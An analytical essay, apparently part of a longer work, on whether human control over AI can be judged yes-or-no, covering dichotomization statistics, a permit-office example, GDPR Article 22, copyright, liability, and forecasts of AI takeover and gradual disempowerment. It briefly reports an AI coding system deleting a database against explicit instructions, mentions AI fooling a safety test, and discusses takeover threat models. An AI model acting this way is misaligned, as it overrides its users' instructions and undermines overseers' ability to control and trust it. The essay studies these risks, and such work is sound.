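Suppose a town council orders its auditor to certify every permit office as either under human control or not. The auditor applies this to the row of 501 offices, in which the official in Office 500 overrules all 500 unwanted recommendations and the official in Office 0 overrules none. The auditor puts the cut-off at 250 overrulings, with these results:

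| Office | Permits against the official's aims | Under human control? |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0 | Yes |
| 250 | 250 | Yes |
| 249 | 251 | No |
| 0 | 500 | No |

Offices 250 and 249 get different answers although they differ by only one permit, while Offices 500 and 250 get the same answer although they differ by 250. Someone who saw only the last column would think that Office 250 is as far from Office 249 as Office 500 is from Office 0.

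Psychologists often do the same thing when they divide people into "high" and "low" groups on a trait they have measured in detail. In *On the Practice of Dichotomization of Quantitative Variables*, MacCallum, Zhang and colleagues see only two ways to justify it. Either the discarded detail is just measurement error, or some benefit makes up for losing it. The first justification does not apply to the row of offices, because the counts there are exact.

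### How much a split loses

Statisticians can calculate the loss. A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two quantities vary together, and its square is the share of the variation in one that goes with variation in the other, often called explained variance. Suppose an auditor has scored many offices for control and wants to know whether offices with higher scores lose fewer appeals. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, replacing them with "high" and "low" multiplies the correlation by

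d = h / √(pq)

Here p and q are the proportions of offices above and below the cut-off, and h is the height of the standard bell curve at that point. If the auditor splits the offices at the median, p and q are both 0.5 and h is 0.399, so d is 0.798. Explained variance is multiplied by d², or 0.637. A correlation of 0.40 would fall to 0.32, and the explained variance from 16% to 10%.

Other cut-offs lose more:

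| Offices above the cut-off | Correlation kept | Explained variance kept |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 64% |
| 25% | 0.73 | 54% |
| 10% | 0.59 | 34% |
| 1% | 0.27 | 7% |

This matters for anyone who uses a cut-off to pick out rare, extreme cases, because that is where a split discards the most.

The 501 offices in the row are spread evenly rather than in a bell curve, so splitting them in the middle loses somewhat less, keeping 0.87 of the correlation and 75% of the explained variance. An auditor with the counts can work out exactly how many permits went against each official's aims, but an auditor with only the certificate knows just that the number is between 0 and 250, or between 251 and 500.

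The loss also makes real patterns harder to find. MacCallum and colleagues report that a study of 50 cases has an 84% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.40, but a 63% chance after a median split. A study of 32 cases would have the same 63% chance with the full scores, so the split reduces the auditor's chance of detecting such a correlation as much as discarding the records of 18 offices would.

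Splitting cases into two groups can strengthen a measured correlation purely by chance. MacCallum and colleagues simulated 10,000 samples of 50 cases with a true correlation of 0.10, and splitting at the median increased the measured correlation in 4,126 of them. So an auditor who finds a stronger pattern after splitting the offices has not shown that there are two kinds of office.

Splitting two measures into "high" and "low" can even create a false pattern. Suppose officials who read more of the file also tend to have more time, but only the reading prevents mistakes. An auditor who has the full figures can see that extra time adds nothing. If the auditor splits offices into "high" and "low" on both measures, the "high reading" group still contains officials who read very different amounts, and those with more time will tend to have read more, so time will seem to have an effect of its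 own. A town that relied on this result might pay for longer hours instead of fuller files. MacCallum and colleagues produced a false effect of this kind in a sample of 100.

These losses don't occur when the outcome itself changes abruptly at the cut-off. If the town's pumps fail once the flood plain has 41 houses, a yes-or-no split at that point captures what matters.

### Aiming just past the line

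The official in Office 249 needs one more overruling to get a certificate. If the auditor only counts overrulings, the official can get it most easily by rejecting a recommendation they agree with. The office then passes by making one of its permits worse.

The official in Office 400 could stop checking after 250 overrulings and still pass, while the one in Office 30 is so far below the cut-off that trying harder may seem pointless. A cut-off at the median would also fail about half the offices however good they all became, and an office could lose its certificate merely because others had improved.

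The council could instead require that officials "exercise real judgement". That standard is harder to meet with one pointless overruling, but it is also harder to check, and two careful auditors might disagree about the same office.

### Why force an answer at all?

Many decisions are all or nothing, so they can't be divided to match each party's share of control. Even if an official had 47% of the control over a refusal to let someone build a house, a judge has to either uphold the refusal or overturn it. Similarly, a council either renews its contract for the AI system or doesn't.

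People also need someone who has to answer for the result. If the official, the head of the office and the developer can each say they had only some control, each can send an applicant to the others. A rule that the official answers for every refusal prevents this, even if it exaggerates how much the official controlled. A plain rule is also easier to check. An applicant can find out whether an official overruled 250 recommendations more easily than whether the official had "adequate" control.

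In *The Use of Vague Language in Law and Adjudication*, Endicott (1997) argues that law can never be free of vagueness, so judges sometimes can't decide a case just by giving effect to the law, and can't always treat like cases alike. But he considers resolving disputes an important duty in itself, which is another reason to require a decision even when there is no right answer to find. An applicant with a borderline case, for example, still needs to know whether to start building.

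Plain rules don't remove every borderline case either. Endicott's example is a Canadian regulation that banned people in certain areas from catching a bullfrog unless its tibia was at least five centimetres long. The drafters had avoided vague phrases such as "large bullfrog", but a frog might have one tibia above the limit and one below, or a curved tibia that measures four centimetres with a ruler and six with a tape. The auditor's rule has similar gaps. If the AI recommends granting a permit and the official grants it but moves the garage, it is unclear whether the official has overruled the AI.

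These reasons support forcing a decision, but not discarding the measurements afterward. A doctor who prescribes a drug to everyone above a certain blood pressure still records each patient's reading, and a council that refuses Office 249 a certificate can publish the count with the refusal.

### Deciding on a line and discovering one

A council that sets the cut-off for human control at 250 overrulings can choose badly, but it can't be factually wrong in the way that an engineer who says the pumps fail at 41 houses can be. If the council later lowers the cut-off to 200, fifty more offices will count as under human control, though nothing in them will have changed.

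People can have good reasons for where they draw a line, even when the line is a matter of decision. Suppose the council can hire a second official for 30,000 dollars a year who would catch every unwanted recommendation that the first one misses, and each one caught saves the town 200 dollars. Hiring is then worthwhile in every office below Office 350, because the first official there misses more than 150 a year.

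This line also answers part of the complaint about near-identical cases. If the council wrongly hires someone for Office 351, it spends 30,000 dollars to save 29,800, so the mistake costs only 200 dollars. When the costs and benefits of acting balance at the cut-off, it matters little which side a nearby case falls on. The complaint is much stronger when the consequences change sharply at the cut-off, for instance if the council closes Office 249 and leaves Office 250 alone. A charge for each permit that goes wrong would avoid that sharp change.

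The line at Office 350 doesn't mark where control ends. If a second official cost twice as much, the line would move to Office 200, but the officials would have exactly as much control as before. Even epistemicists would have to let the council choose a line, since they think nobody can find the true one.

Likewise, when international courts decided between "effective" and "overall" control of armed groups, they were choosing a rule, not discovering what control is. Three more recent legal questions about people and machines show how much depends on where a rule requires a yes-or-no answer.

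### Decisions based "solely" on automated processing

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. If "solely" is read literally, a company might escape the rule by having an employee sign whatever the computer produces.

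*OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) was the first case in which the EU's highest court, the CJEU, interpreted the article, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023). A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. SCHUFA would not disclose in detail how it had calculated her score, and said that its partners made the actual decisions.

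The CJEU held that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that banks refuse a consumer's loan application in almost all cases when the score is too low. The CJEU reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, companies could get around Article 22. Consumers would also be less protected, because SCHUFA would not have to explain the score and the bank generally couldn't. Scoring of this kind is therefore unlawful unless necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent.

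The judges kept the yes-or-no question but asked it about an earlier step, where a signature at the end makes no difference. This left the test somewhat vague, because they gave no percentage for "strongly". Suppose the AI in the permit office scored the applicants themselves, so that the rule could apply. If the official follows 45 of its 50 recommendations to refuse, it is debatable whether that is "almost all". A fixed limit of 95% would settle the matter, but the office could then stay under it by overruling a few recommendations for show.

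Article 22 may change, because the European Commission has proposed amending it as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. The campaign group EDRi (2026) objected that the proposal would shift the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The first compromise draft among the member states appears to have dropped that change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that talks with the European Parliament will begin once Parliament has its own position, which it expects to reach in February. Until Parliament and the member states agree on a new text, the 2023 interpretation stands.

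Britain has rewritten its version of the rule. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it. This makes it harder to avoid the rule by having a person merely sign off on the decision, but someone must still decide how much involvement is meaningful.

### Protecting the parts of a work

The US Copyright Office asks whether a person controlled the expression in a work. The second part of its report *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, published in January 2025, concludes that prompts alone do not give users of current systems enough control to count as authors of the output. It compares repeatedly revising a prompt to re-rolling dice. The user gets more results to choose from, but no more control over how the system produces them.

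The U.S. Copyright Office can assess parts of a work separately instead of giving one answer for the whole. It can protect text that a person wrote, a person's creative arrangement of AI-generated material, or a person's changes to that material, and leave the rest unprotected. In 2023 it did this for *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic book with pictures generated by Midjourney. The author kept copyright in the words and in the selection and arrangement of words and pictures, but not in the individual pictures.

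Asking who controls each part of an outcome preserves much of the information that a single verdict would discard, and the permit office could use the same method. If the official writes a permit's conditions without help, the official controls those conditions, whoever controls the choice to grant or refuse the permit. But the method only works when an outcome has parts that can be assessed separately. The choice to grant or refuse has no such parts, so it is more like Lewontin's example of a wall where one man mixes the mortar and another lays the bricks than his example where both men lay bricks.

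The Copyright Office must also answer yes or no for each part of a work. If an artist repainted an AI-generated picture a little at a time, the Office would at some stage have to say that the changes were enough for copyright. It decides such cases one by one. In March 2025 a federal appeals court in Washington confirmed that a copyrighted work needs a human author, but it didn't have to decide how much a person must contribute, because the applicant had named a machine as the only author.

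### A third of the fault

American juries can often divide fault by percentage. In 2019 a Tesla with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on ran through a junction in Florida and hit a parked car. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside the parked car. The driver was reaching for his dropped phone. In August 2025, in *Benavides v. Tesla*, a federal jury in Miami assigned 33% of the fault to Tesla and 67% to the driver. Tesla said it would appeal.

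Under a rule that put all the blame on one party, the jury would have had to ignore either the driver's inattention or the faults it found in Tesla's conduct. When a jury assigns percentages, a small change in its view changes what each party owes only slightly. The jury set compensation at about 129 million dollars, so Tesla's share came to about 42.6 million, and each percentage point was worth about 1.3 million.

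But the percentages measure fault, not control, and a driver who isn't looking at the road may be largely at fault while having little control. The figures must also add up to 100, as in the schemes for dividing joint results, and it is hard to imagine evidence showing that Tesla's share was 33% rather than 30%.

Even though the jury assigned percentages, it still had to answer yes-or-no questions. It had to find Tesla liable before it could assign the company any share, and it had to decide whether Tesla's conduct was bad enough to deserve punishment. It decided that it was, and ordered Tesla to pay 200 million dollars in punitive damages, more than four times the company's share of the compensation.

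### A third category

An auditor could allow "partly" as well as "yes" and "no". This loses somewhat less information, though it requires two cutoffs instead of one. Dividing normally distributed scores into three equal groups (low, middle and high) preserves about 89% of the correlation and 79% of the explained variance, compared with 80% and 64% for two equal groups.

Statisticians disagree about whether that is good enough. Andrew Gelman had suggested dividing a variable into three parts, and in *Gary McClelland agrees with me* (2015) he published a reply from McClelland, who thought this was also a mistake. McClelland accepted that comparing the top and bottom groups is better than a median split if a social scientist has to simplify to explain. He strongly advised against it for an industrial process, where the correlation is probably very high and people want precision, because the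 loss of efficiency would be extreme.

Accountants have a third category that works differently. Under the international standard IFRS 11, companies have joint control of a business when they have agreed by contract to share control and decisions about its main activities require the unanimous consent of those sharing it. Two arrangements show how it works, each requiring 75% of the votes for a decision:

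| Votes | Who has joint control? |
|---|---|
| A 50%, B 30%, C 20% | A and B |
| A 50%, B 25%, C 25% | Nobody |

In the first business, A and B must agree, and C's vote can't replace B's. In the second, A can reach 75% with either B or C, so no particular group has to agree unless the contract names one. In Moon and Boudreaux's terms, the first business has one minimal decisive coalition and the second has two.

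Joint control in accounting has its own test, which a business can clearly pass or fail, so it isn't a category for unclear cases. If an AI could count as a party to an agreement to share control, a permit office with the two-key rule would pass, because the official and the AI must both approve each permit. The original permit office would fail, because the official can decide alone. Accountants would say that the official has control, no matter what the AI left out of the file, which is the same result the final-say test gave.

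### Separate axes

Definitions of "loss of control" also give conflicting answers. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) compares two that large groups of experts helped to write. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The International AI Safety Report counts only cases where AI systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". An AI coding system once wiped a company's database despite explicit instructions to change nothing. This was a loss of control on a broad reading of the first definition, but not under the second, because people easily regained control.

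Stix and colleagues place cases on two axes. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which they compare to stopping a row of falling dominoes. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios of lost control, of which 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage. They divided the chart into three zones. "Deviation" is limited and easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control is very harmful but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control would be permanent and affect everyone, as extinction would.

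Using zones reintroduces cut-offs, and the one between the first two zones is at about 1.4 billion dollars of damage. Stix and colleagues based it on a 2011 American risk assessment, which counted a cyberattack on data as a national event if it cost at least 1 billion, and they adjusted that figure for inflation. The same assessment used 100 million for floods and earthquakes. The line is clearly a choice, and they say that none of their boundaries is exact. But the choice doesn't affect their 12 scenarios, because even the least expensive would cost about 30 billion. A good check on any forced answer is to move the cut-off to another reasonable place and see which answers change.

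The middle zone runs from $1.4 billion to roughly $550 trillion, so its largest disasters cost almost 400,000 times as much as its smallest. Stix and colleagues expect further research to divide the zone more finely.

Stix and colleagues also used the same estimate of damage for both axes, because the scenarios contained little detail about persistence. Every scenario therefore has the same score on each axis, and the chart contains no more information than a single scale would.

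The axes are also limited because they describe harm rather than control. Chin and colleagues point out that Stix and colleagues don't define control. Stix and colleagues also leave human disempowerment out of their study because it is so uncertain. A society in which people lived comfortably but had lost their say in how it was run might suffer no economic damage and would be hard to place on this chart.

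Separate axes are more useful when someone measures each one independently. Suppose that in one permit office 300 permits a year go against the official's aims, but the office could restore full human checking within a week. In another, only 100 do, but nobody on the staff can decide a file without the AI, and training replacements would take ten years. "Not in control" might be true of both offices, and an average might score them equally, but they need different remedies. If the council can afford to fix only one this year, it still has to decide how many bad permits it would accept to avoid a ten-year wait.

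## How should forecasts treat outcomes that neither side clearly controls?

Suppose the town council asks a forecaster who will control the town's planning in ten years. The forecaster gives a 50% chance that people clearly will and 20% that AI clearly will. The other 30% goes to hybrid outcomes, which fit neither description clearly. In one such outcome, officials might catch about half of the recommendations they disagree with, like the officials in the middle of the row.

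The council wants a single probability of AI control, but the same beliefs about the town lead to different figures depending on how the council treats hybrids. The figure is 20% if hybrids don't count as AI control and 50% if they do. If the council plans to throw out the forecast whenever a hybrid occurs, the forecaster should say 29%, because clear AI control accounts for 20 of the 70 percentage points left after excluding hybrids.

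Two forecasters who report 20% and 50% chances of AI control may disagree only about how to classify hybrid outcomes. A reader who hears "20% for AI control" may also wrongly conclude that human control has an 80% chance, when the forecaster gave clear human control only 50%.

### A range

The forecaster could answer "20% to 50%". For a supervaluationist, each way of making "AI control" precise gives its own probability. Excluding every hybrid gives 20%, including them all gives 50%, and the rest give something in between. The range can also be scored if the forecaster states the rule for each end in advance, since each end is then an ordinary forecast.

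People usually read a range as doubt about the facts and expect it to narrow with more research. This range could widen instead, because a forecaster who became certain that a hybrid was coming would give a range of 0% to 100%, as might someone who knew nothing.

The ends of the range may be unclear too, because some outcomes are borderline hybrids. In *Vagueness and imprecise credence*, Mahtani (2019) argues that supervaluationism can accommodate this higher-order vagueness in a way that a rival theory, on which a person's belief can be a set of probabilities, can't. But a forecaster who has to publish a range must still pick two numbers for its ends.

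A range may also fail to settle a decision. If the council will train extra staff only when AI control is at least 30% likely, a forecast of 20% to 50% isn't enough for it to decide.

### The expected degree of truth

Smith, whose theory of degrees of truth came up earlier, also uses those degrees to explain belief. On his proposal, how strongly we should believe a statement is its expected truth value. We list the ways things could turn out, multiply the probability of each by how true the statement would be, and add the results:

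degree of belief = P(w₁) × truth in w₁ + … + P(wₙ) × truth in wₙ

Suppose an auditor thinks an office is equally likely to be Office 400, where "the official is in control" is 0.8 true, or Office 250, where it is 0.5 true. The auditor's degree of belief that the official is in control should be 0.65. If the auditor instead thinks Office 400 is four times as likely as Office 250, it should be 0.74.

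If "AI controls planning" is half true of every hybrid, the result for the council's question is 0.5 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 35%. Lotfi Zadeh, who founded fuzzy set theory, defined the probability of a "fuzzy event" this way in 1968.

The figure depends heavily on the 0.5. If hybrids were only 0.2 true, the forecast would be 26%, and if they were 0.8 true, 44%. Keefe (2016) raises a related objection in *Degrees of belief, expected and actual*. In the example, Bob is slightly more willing than Cam to call a borderline man tall, though both know the man's exact height. Bob seems to believe "he is tall" more strongly, but Smith's formula uses the statement's actual degree of truth, so it gives Bob and Cam the same degree of belief. We could fix this by letting each forecaster judge for themselves how true the statement would be. But two forecasters who agree on 50, 20 and 30 could then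 report 26% and 44%, and we again couldn't tell whether they disagree about the town.

Keefe mentions a way to get a number like 35% without degrees of truth. If half of the sharpenings count a hybrid as AI control, we can give it a weight of one half. She thinks such figures may sometimes be useful for modelling beliefs, but she doesn't expect them to match people's actual states of mind in any uniform way.

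Smith's rules also give an odd result for the statement "AI controls planning or it doesn't". It is only half true of hybrids, like the same kind of statement about Office 250, so its expected truth is 85%, even though most people would call it certain.

### Why 35% may not be enough to act on

Smith argues that vagueness and uncertainty must combine into one degree of belief because people can act in only one way at a time. For example, someone facing a barking dog can't both back away slowly and run off screaming. Keefe replies that a single action doesn't show that a single degree of belief produced it. In an example she adapts from Dorothy Edgington, someone who wants coffee may not want a drink halfway between coffee and tea at all, even if it counts as coffee to degree 0.5.

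The same figure can also come from different expectations. One forecaster might give 35% to clear AI control and 65% to clear human control. Another might give 70% to hybrids and 30% to clear human control. Both get 35%, but the first expects a definite answer and the second mostly doesn't. Smith himself thinks people shouldn't place ordinary bets on a vague claim, because nobody could settle the bets. On that view, the first forecaster can reasonably bet and the second should hesitate. *Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Rational Decision* makes a similar objection. It describes two rational people who have the same preferences and the same overall degree of belief but make different decisions, and concludes that the two kinds of belief should stay separate.

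A town council deciding whether to train extra staff needs separate probabilities for clear AI control of planning (20%) and for a hybrid (30%). Suppose the training costs 40,000 dollars and saves 100,000 if AI clearly controls planning. A single forecast of 35%, which counts a hybrid as half, gives an expected saving of 35,000, less than the training costs. That figure is right only if the training saves half as much in a hybrid. If it saves 80,000 there, perhaps because half-checked mistakes are the hardest to find, the expected saving is 20,000 plus 24,000, or 44,000, and the council should pay for the training.

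### Scoring a forecast when a hybrid occurs

Forecasting platforms often score a forecast by its squared error, the square of the distance between the forecast and the result. A yes counts as 1 and a no as 0, and lower scores are better. If a hybrid occurs, a forecast of 35% gets a score that depends on how the platform records it:

| The hybrid counts as | Squared error of a 35% forecast | Best forecast in advance |
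|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1225 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 0.0225 | 35% |
| 1 | 0.4225 | 50% |

The last column shows what someone who believes 50, 20 and 30 should report if they know the rule. To see why it is 35% when hybrids count as 0.5, call the report r. The expected error is

0.5 × r² + 0.3 × (r − 0.5)² + 0.2 × (r − 1)² = (r − 0.35)² + 0.1525

The 0.1525 comes from not knowing what will happen, and no choice of r can reduce it. The other part is zero only when r is 0.35. Reporting 20% or 50% instead raises the expected error to 0.175. In general, forecasters minimize their expected squared error by reporting the average of the results they expect. When the results are degrees of truth, that average is the expected degree of truth.

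If the platform instead used the plain distance between forecast and result as the score, every report from 0% to 50% would have the same expected error, 0.35, so the forecaster would have no incentive to report the honest figure.

Squared error doesn't show that 0.5 is the right value for a hybrid, either. If the platform recorded hybrids as 0.9, the best report would be 47%. If the platform insists on a yes or no but hasn't said which a hybrid gets, the forecaster also has to predict the judge's ruling. Someone who thinks the judge will call a hybrid "AI control" four times out of five should report 44%, which combines a forecast about the town with one about the judge.

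### How forecasting sites settle unclear cases

People who judge real forecasts face unclear cases quite often. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* discusses a market on whether Iran's supreme leader would be out of power, which could include being prevented from fulfilling his duties. Read literally, that might include missing an important meeting because he was stuck in a lift for half an hour. Kalshi, a prediction market, has a staff member with good judgement decide whether a situation meets the criteria.

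Questions about the long-term future of AI leave much more room for judgement. Aaronson and Barak, in *Five Worlds of AI*, describe five possible futures and give them no probabilities. Forecasters have since done so on Manifold, where people trade with play money, and on Metaculus, which collects forecasts. Manifold's *Which AI future will we get?* and Manifold's *Which Scott Aaronson AI world will come to pass?* both look ahead to 2150, while Metaculus' *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024) resolves in 2050. Older snapshots of the three gave these figures:

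| World | *Which AI future* | *Which Scott Aaronson AI world* | Metaculus |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Fizzle: AI has less impact than people expected | 6% | 10% | 12% |
| Futurama: great advances, with AI still a tool | 36% | 36% | 27% |
| AI-Dystopia: great harm, but civilisation continues | 9% | 9% | 25% |
| Singularia: autonomous AI treats people well | 19% | 38% | 20% |
| Paperclipalypse: autonomous AI causes extinction | 30% | 7% | 17% |

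The two Manifold markets had very different probabilities for the last two worlds, but almost the same total for autonomous AI, 49% and 45%. So traders in the two markets seem to have disagreed much more about whether autonomous AI would be kind than about whether AI would become autonomous. The snapshots may come from different dates, so this is only weak evidence about what people believed.

A hybrid outcome doesn't fit neatly into any of the five worlds. Suppose people in 2150 still choose their towns' general aims, but AI systems have gradually shaped those aims and do everything else. AI would then be more than a tool but not fully autonomous.

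*Which AI future will we get?* is a Manifold market that its creator says will resolve to the closest option, or perhaps to a mixture in an edge case. A mixture could pay half to Futurama and half to Singularia. This resembles a bet whose winnings depend on how true a claim is, which Keefe calls unworkable in practice because nobody could settle it. The market's creator can settle it, but only by choosing the proportions. The creator also plans to use the market's own probabilities as a guide to the result, so traders are partly predicting how other traders will bet.

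The other Manifold market will resolve on the opinions of the site's moderators in 2150. One trader asked what would happen if there were several godlike AI systems and only some were benevolent. The date also matters because, as Aaronson and Barak note, humanity could move from one world to another, so the same history could count as Futurama in 2050 and Singularia in 2150.

Some resolution rules require a single answer even when several parties contribute to an outcome. Manifold's *If AI wipes out humanity, which organization(s) will be primarily responsible* resolves to the developer of the AI system "most causally responsible" for the extinction. This rule works only if causes can be ranked, which Baron and colleagues deny. In one snapshot, the probabilities of the thirteen options added up to 365%, though the rule seems to allow only one winner. The prices may mean very little, because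 trading was light and no trader would survive to collect winnings.

### Forecasting measurable parts

A forecaster could avoid the word "control" and predict something measurable. For example, the council could ask whether officials will overrule fewer than 5% of the AI's recommendations in ten years, and whether the office could decide its files for a week without the AI. A forecaster can answer both questions without deciding how to classify hybrid outcomes.

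The Forecasting Research Institute tried something similar with "administrative disempowerment". In Manifold's *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?*, the answer is yes if credible sources report at least one of five kinds of event. These include AI systems:

- cutting off at least 1% of a country's population from all or much of their money for a year
- being responsible for stopping at least 5% of voting-age citizens in a liberal democracy from voting in a national election
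- being responsible for restricting the movement of more than 3% of a country's residents for three months.

The other two concern access to the internet, and to housing or jobs.

These thresholds are far more precise than "AI control", but a commenter objected that most people would understand administrative disempowerment as AI taking over a national government, perhaps by manipulation or force. The five questions can therefore be easy to settle without covering what people wanted to know. A threshold could also be met without such a takeover, for example if a badly designed fraud filter froze 1% of bank accounts in a country whose government was otherwise firmly in charge.

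The word "responsible" also raises the difficulty about hybrids. Suppose an AI system recommends removing 6% of voters from the register, and election officials approve nearly all of its recommendations. We can measure the 6%, but deciding whether the AI was responsible raises the same problem as the permit office. The institute could have asked instead whether 5% of citizens would lose their vote after an AI system recommended it. That question would be easier to answer, though it would also count cases in which officials checked every name.

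Separate forecasts also leave out how the events depend on one another. With a 5% chance for each of the five events, the chance of at least one would be 23% if they were independent and 5% if they always occurred together. A forecaster who wants an overall figure has to estimate this dependence too.

Manifold's market stood at 34% in an older snapshot. Metaculus' *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?* stood at 7.9%, from 16 forecasters. With so few participants, the gap is weak evidence about either the question or the risk.

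### Christiano's warning of a takeover within three years

In November 2026 Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and used to lead alignment research at OpenAI, gave a series of lectures in Toronto. He began by saying there is a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, reports that Christiano called the risk "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, records him saying the risk for the coming year is more like 10% than 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers rush ahead without precautions.

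Christiano defined a takeover as an outcome in which AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots" in the sense that humans do today, and anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as an ordinary person trying to stop the US military. This definition excludes many hybrids, such as one in which AI systems make nearly every decision but a government can still shut them down, or one in which people lose their influence to markets that no AI system is steering. The forecast therefore doesn't imply a 50% chance that people stay in charge, because the 50% without a takeover includes hybrids as well as clear human control.

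Some cases would be borderline even under this definition. A government might be able to shut the AI systems down, but doing so would take two years and cost a tenth of national income. It is unclear whether that government is as helpless as someone facing the US military.

News reports of a forecast can substitute a different event. The headline of Field (2026), *'Sock puppets'*, is about AI "outsmarting human control", which a model could do by fooling a single safety test. Wells's subheading says that AI will probably kill most of us. Christiano did tell the audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room, but the most likely of many causes can have a probability well below 50%. He said separately that many people would be reasonably likely to die during a takeover or shortly afterwards. Takeover, mass death and outsmarting people are three events,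 and a forecaster could reasonably give each a different probability.

In *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026), Christiano also says that someone on the street might not know whether AI had caused a problem, or whether a government or technology companies had caused it by abusing AI. The question of who was in control might still have a clear answer that people lack the evidence to find. A forecasting platform that relies on credible reports could then record the wrong result.

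### Gradual disempowerment by route or by result

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, by Tom Davidson, responds to Kulveit and colleagues' argument about gradual disempowerment. Davidson thinks the most convincing versions of the argument either depend on misalignment, meaning AI systems that don't pursue the aims people intended, or end with a few people holding most of the power. He guesses that every human losing power even though alignment has been solved is a tenth as likely as extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

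His main reason is that a few dozen people lead the dominant countries and AI companies. If alignment were solved, these leaders could ask truthful AI systems whether they were about to lose power, and they would be few enough to agree on how to prevent it. Davidson finds the argument more plausible if AI is somewhat misaligned but doesn't seek power.

How likely "gradual disempowerment" is depends on whether the phrase refers to how people lose power or to who has it afterwards. These invented figures show the difference:

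| | A few people end up in power | No people do |
|---|---|---|
| Someone, or an AI system, seizes power | 10% | 10% |
| Nobody seizes power, but people lose influence gradually | 8% | 2% |

The probability is 10% if the phrase covers everything that happens gradually, and 2% if it also requires that all humans lose power. Davidson accepts that a gradual process could concentrate power without anyone trying to seize it, so he and a critic could agree on every figure in the table and still report probabilities that differ by a factor of five.

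Davidson also questions whether handing decisions to AI means losing control. He thinks aligned AI could increase people's effective control because it would be more competent than they are. Suppose the permit official lets an AI system decide every application by the official's own standards, and so gets the intended outcome more often. The AI is in control if control belongs to whoever decides, but the official may have gained some control if it means the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them. Forecasters who expect this arrangement to become common could count it in the 50%, the 20% or the 30%.

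His own version of the scenario is harder to classify. About twenty leading AI companies compete, and slightly misaligned systems give their users an advantage. People come to accept that AI systems pursue their own preferences some of the time, and buy AI products that play down the risks. Those who object control a shrinking share of the economy. Humanity ends up with less and less, even though people choose every step. A forecast of the share of resources that people direct each year would describe this better than a single probability of AI control.

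### Human takeover and AI takeover

Davidson also wrote Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, which compares a takeover by AI with one in which a person or small group uses AI to seize power. He leans towards thinking AI takeover would be less bad. Developers train AI systems to be kind and honest, whereas evolution often rewarded selfishness in humans, and people who seize power are probably worse than average. He also expects AI systems to make fewer disastrous mistakes. Against this, an AI takeover would suggest that attempts to align the AI had failed, and developers may train future systems mostly to succeed at tasks and much less to be kind.

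Davidson treats AI takeover and human takeover as separate cases but mentions in passing that a human ruler could follow AI advice. A dictator who followed it nine times out of ten would be much like the permit official. Suppose a forecaster gives 10% to a clear AI takeover, 10% to a clear human takeover and 10% to such a ruler. The probability of AI takeover is then 10% or 20%, depending on how the ruler is classified, but the probability of a takeover of any kind is 30%. If a decision depends only on whether most people lose power, the forecaster can use the 30% figure without classifying the ruler.

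Wider categories may also reduce disagreement between forecasters. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* compared people who were worried about AI with sceptics, and found that they disagreed less when they considered the next thousand years and a wider range of severe outcomes, such as a large fall in human well-being. The longer period may explain part of this. The two groups also had different expectations about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to human extinction, among other things, and changing the categories would not remove that disagreement.

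### The level of agency and the chance of losing it for good

A forecast of who will be in control in ten years doesn't show whether people could recover control later. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, from October 2026, therefore pairs its 0-to-1 level of human agency, H, with a probability, Q. This is the chance that people avoid losing meaningful agency permanently, given that a specified hazardous process F takes place:

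P(permanent loss | F) = 1 − Q

Suppose F is the adoption of the same AI system by every permit office in the country, and a forecaster makes these estimates for two towns:

| | H in ten years | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Town A | 0.3 | 0.95 |
| Town B | 0.8 | 0.60 |

Officials in Town A will follow the AI almost everywhere, but the town keeps trained staff and can cancel the contract. Officials in Town B will catch most bad recommendations, but nobody is training their successors. Town B will have more human control in ten years, but its chance of permanently losing that control is 40% given F, compared with 5% for Town A. If F has a 50% chance of happening, it adds 20 percentage points to Town B's overall risk of permanent loss, on top of any risk without F.

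*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes the same point about catastrophes. The total probability of a permanent disaster is the probability of one that involves a civilisation-scale catastrophe plus the probability of one that doesn't. Suppose a catastrophe has a 20% chance and people would avoid every permanent loss in 60% of such cases. The remaining 40% of cases add 8% to the total. If gradual disempowerment without a catastrophe adds another 5%, the total is 13%, and a forecaster who asks only about catastrophes will miss more than a third of it.

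Hybrids are easier to handle when the question is about permanent loss. Suppose that permanent loss would follow half of the clear cases of AI control, a tenth of the hybrids and none of the clear cases of human control. The original forecast of 50% human control, 20% AI control and 30% hybrids then gives a 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 13%, chance of permanent loss. This is lower than the 20%, 35% or 50% chance of AI control found by counting none, half or all of the hybrids. It also doesn't depend on that choice, because it uses the chance that a hybrid leads to permanent loss rather than the share of control that people keep.

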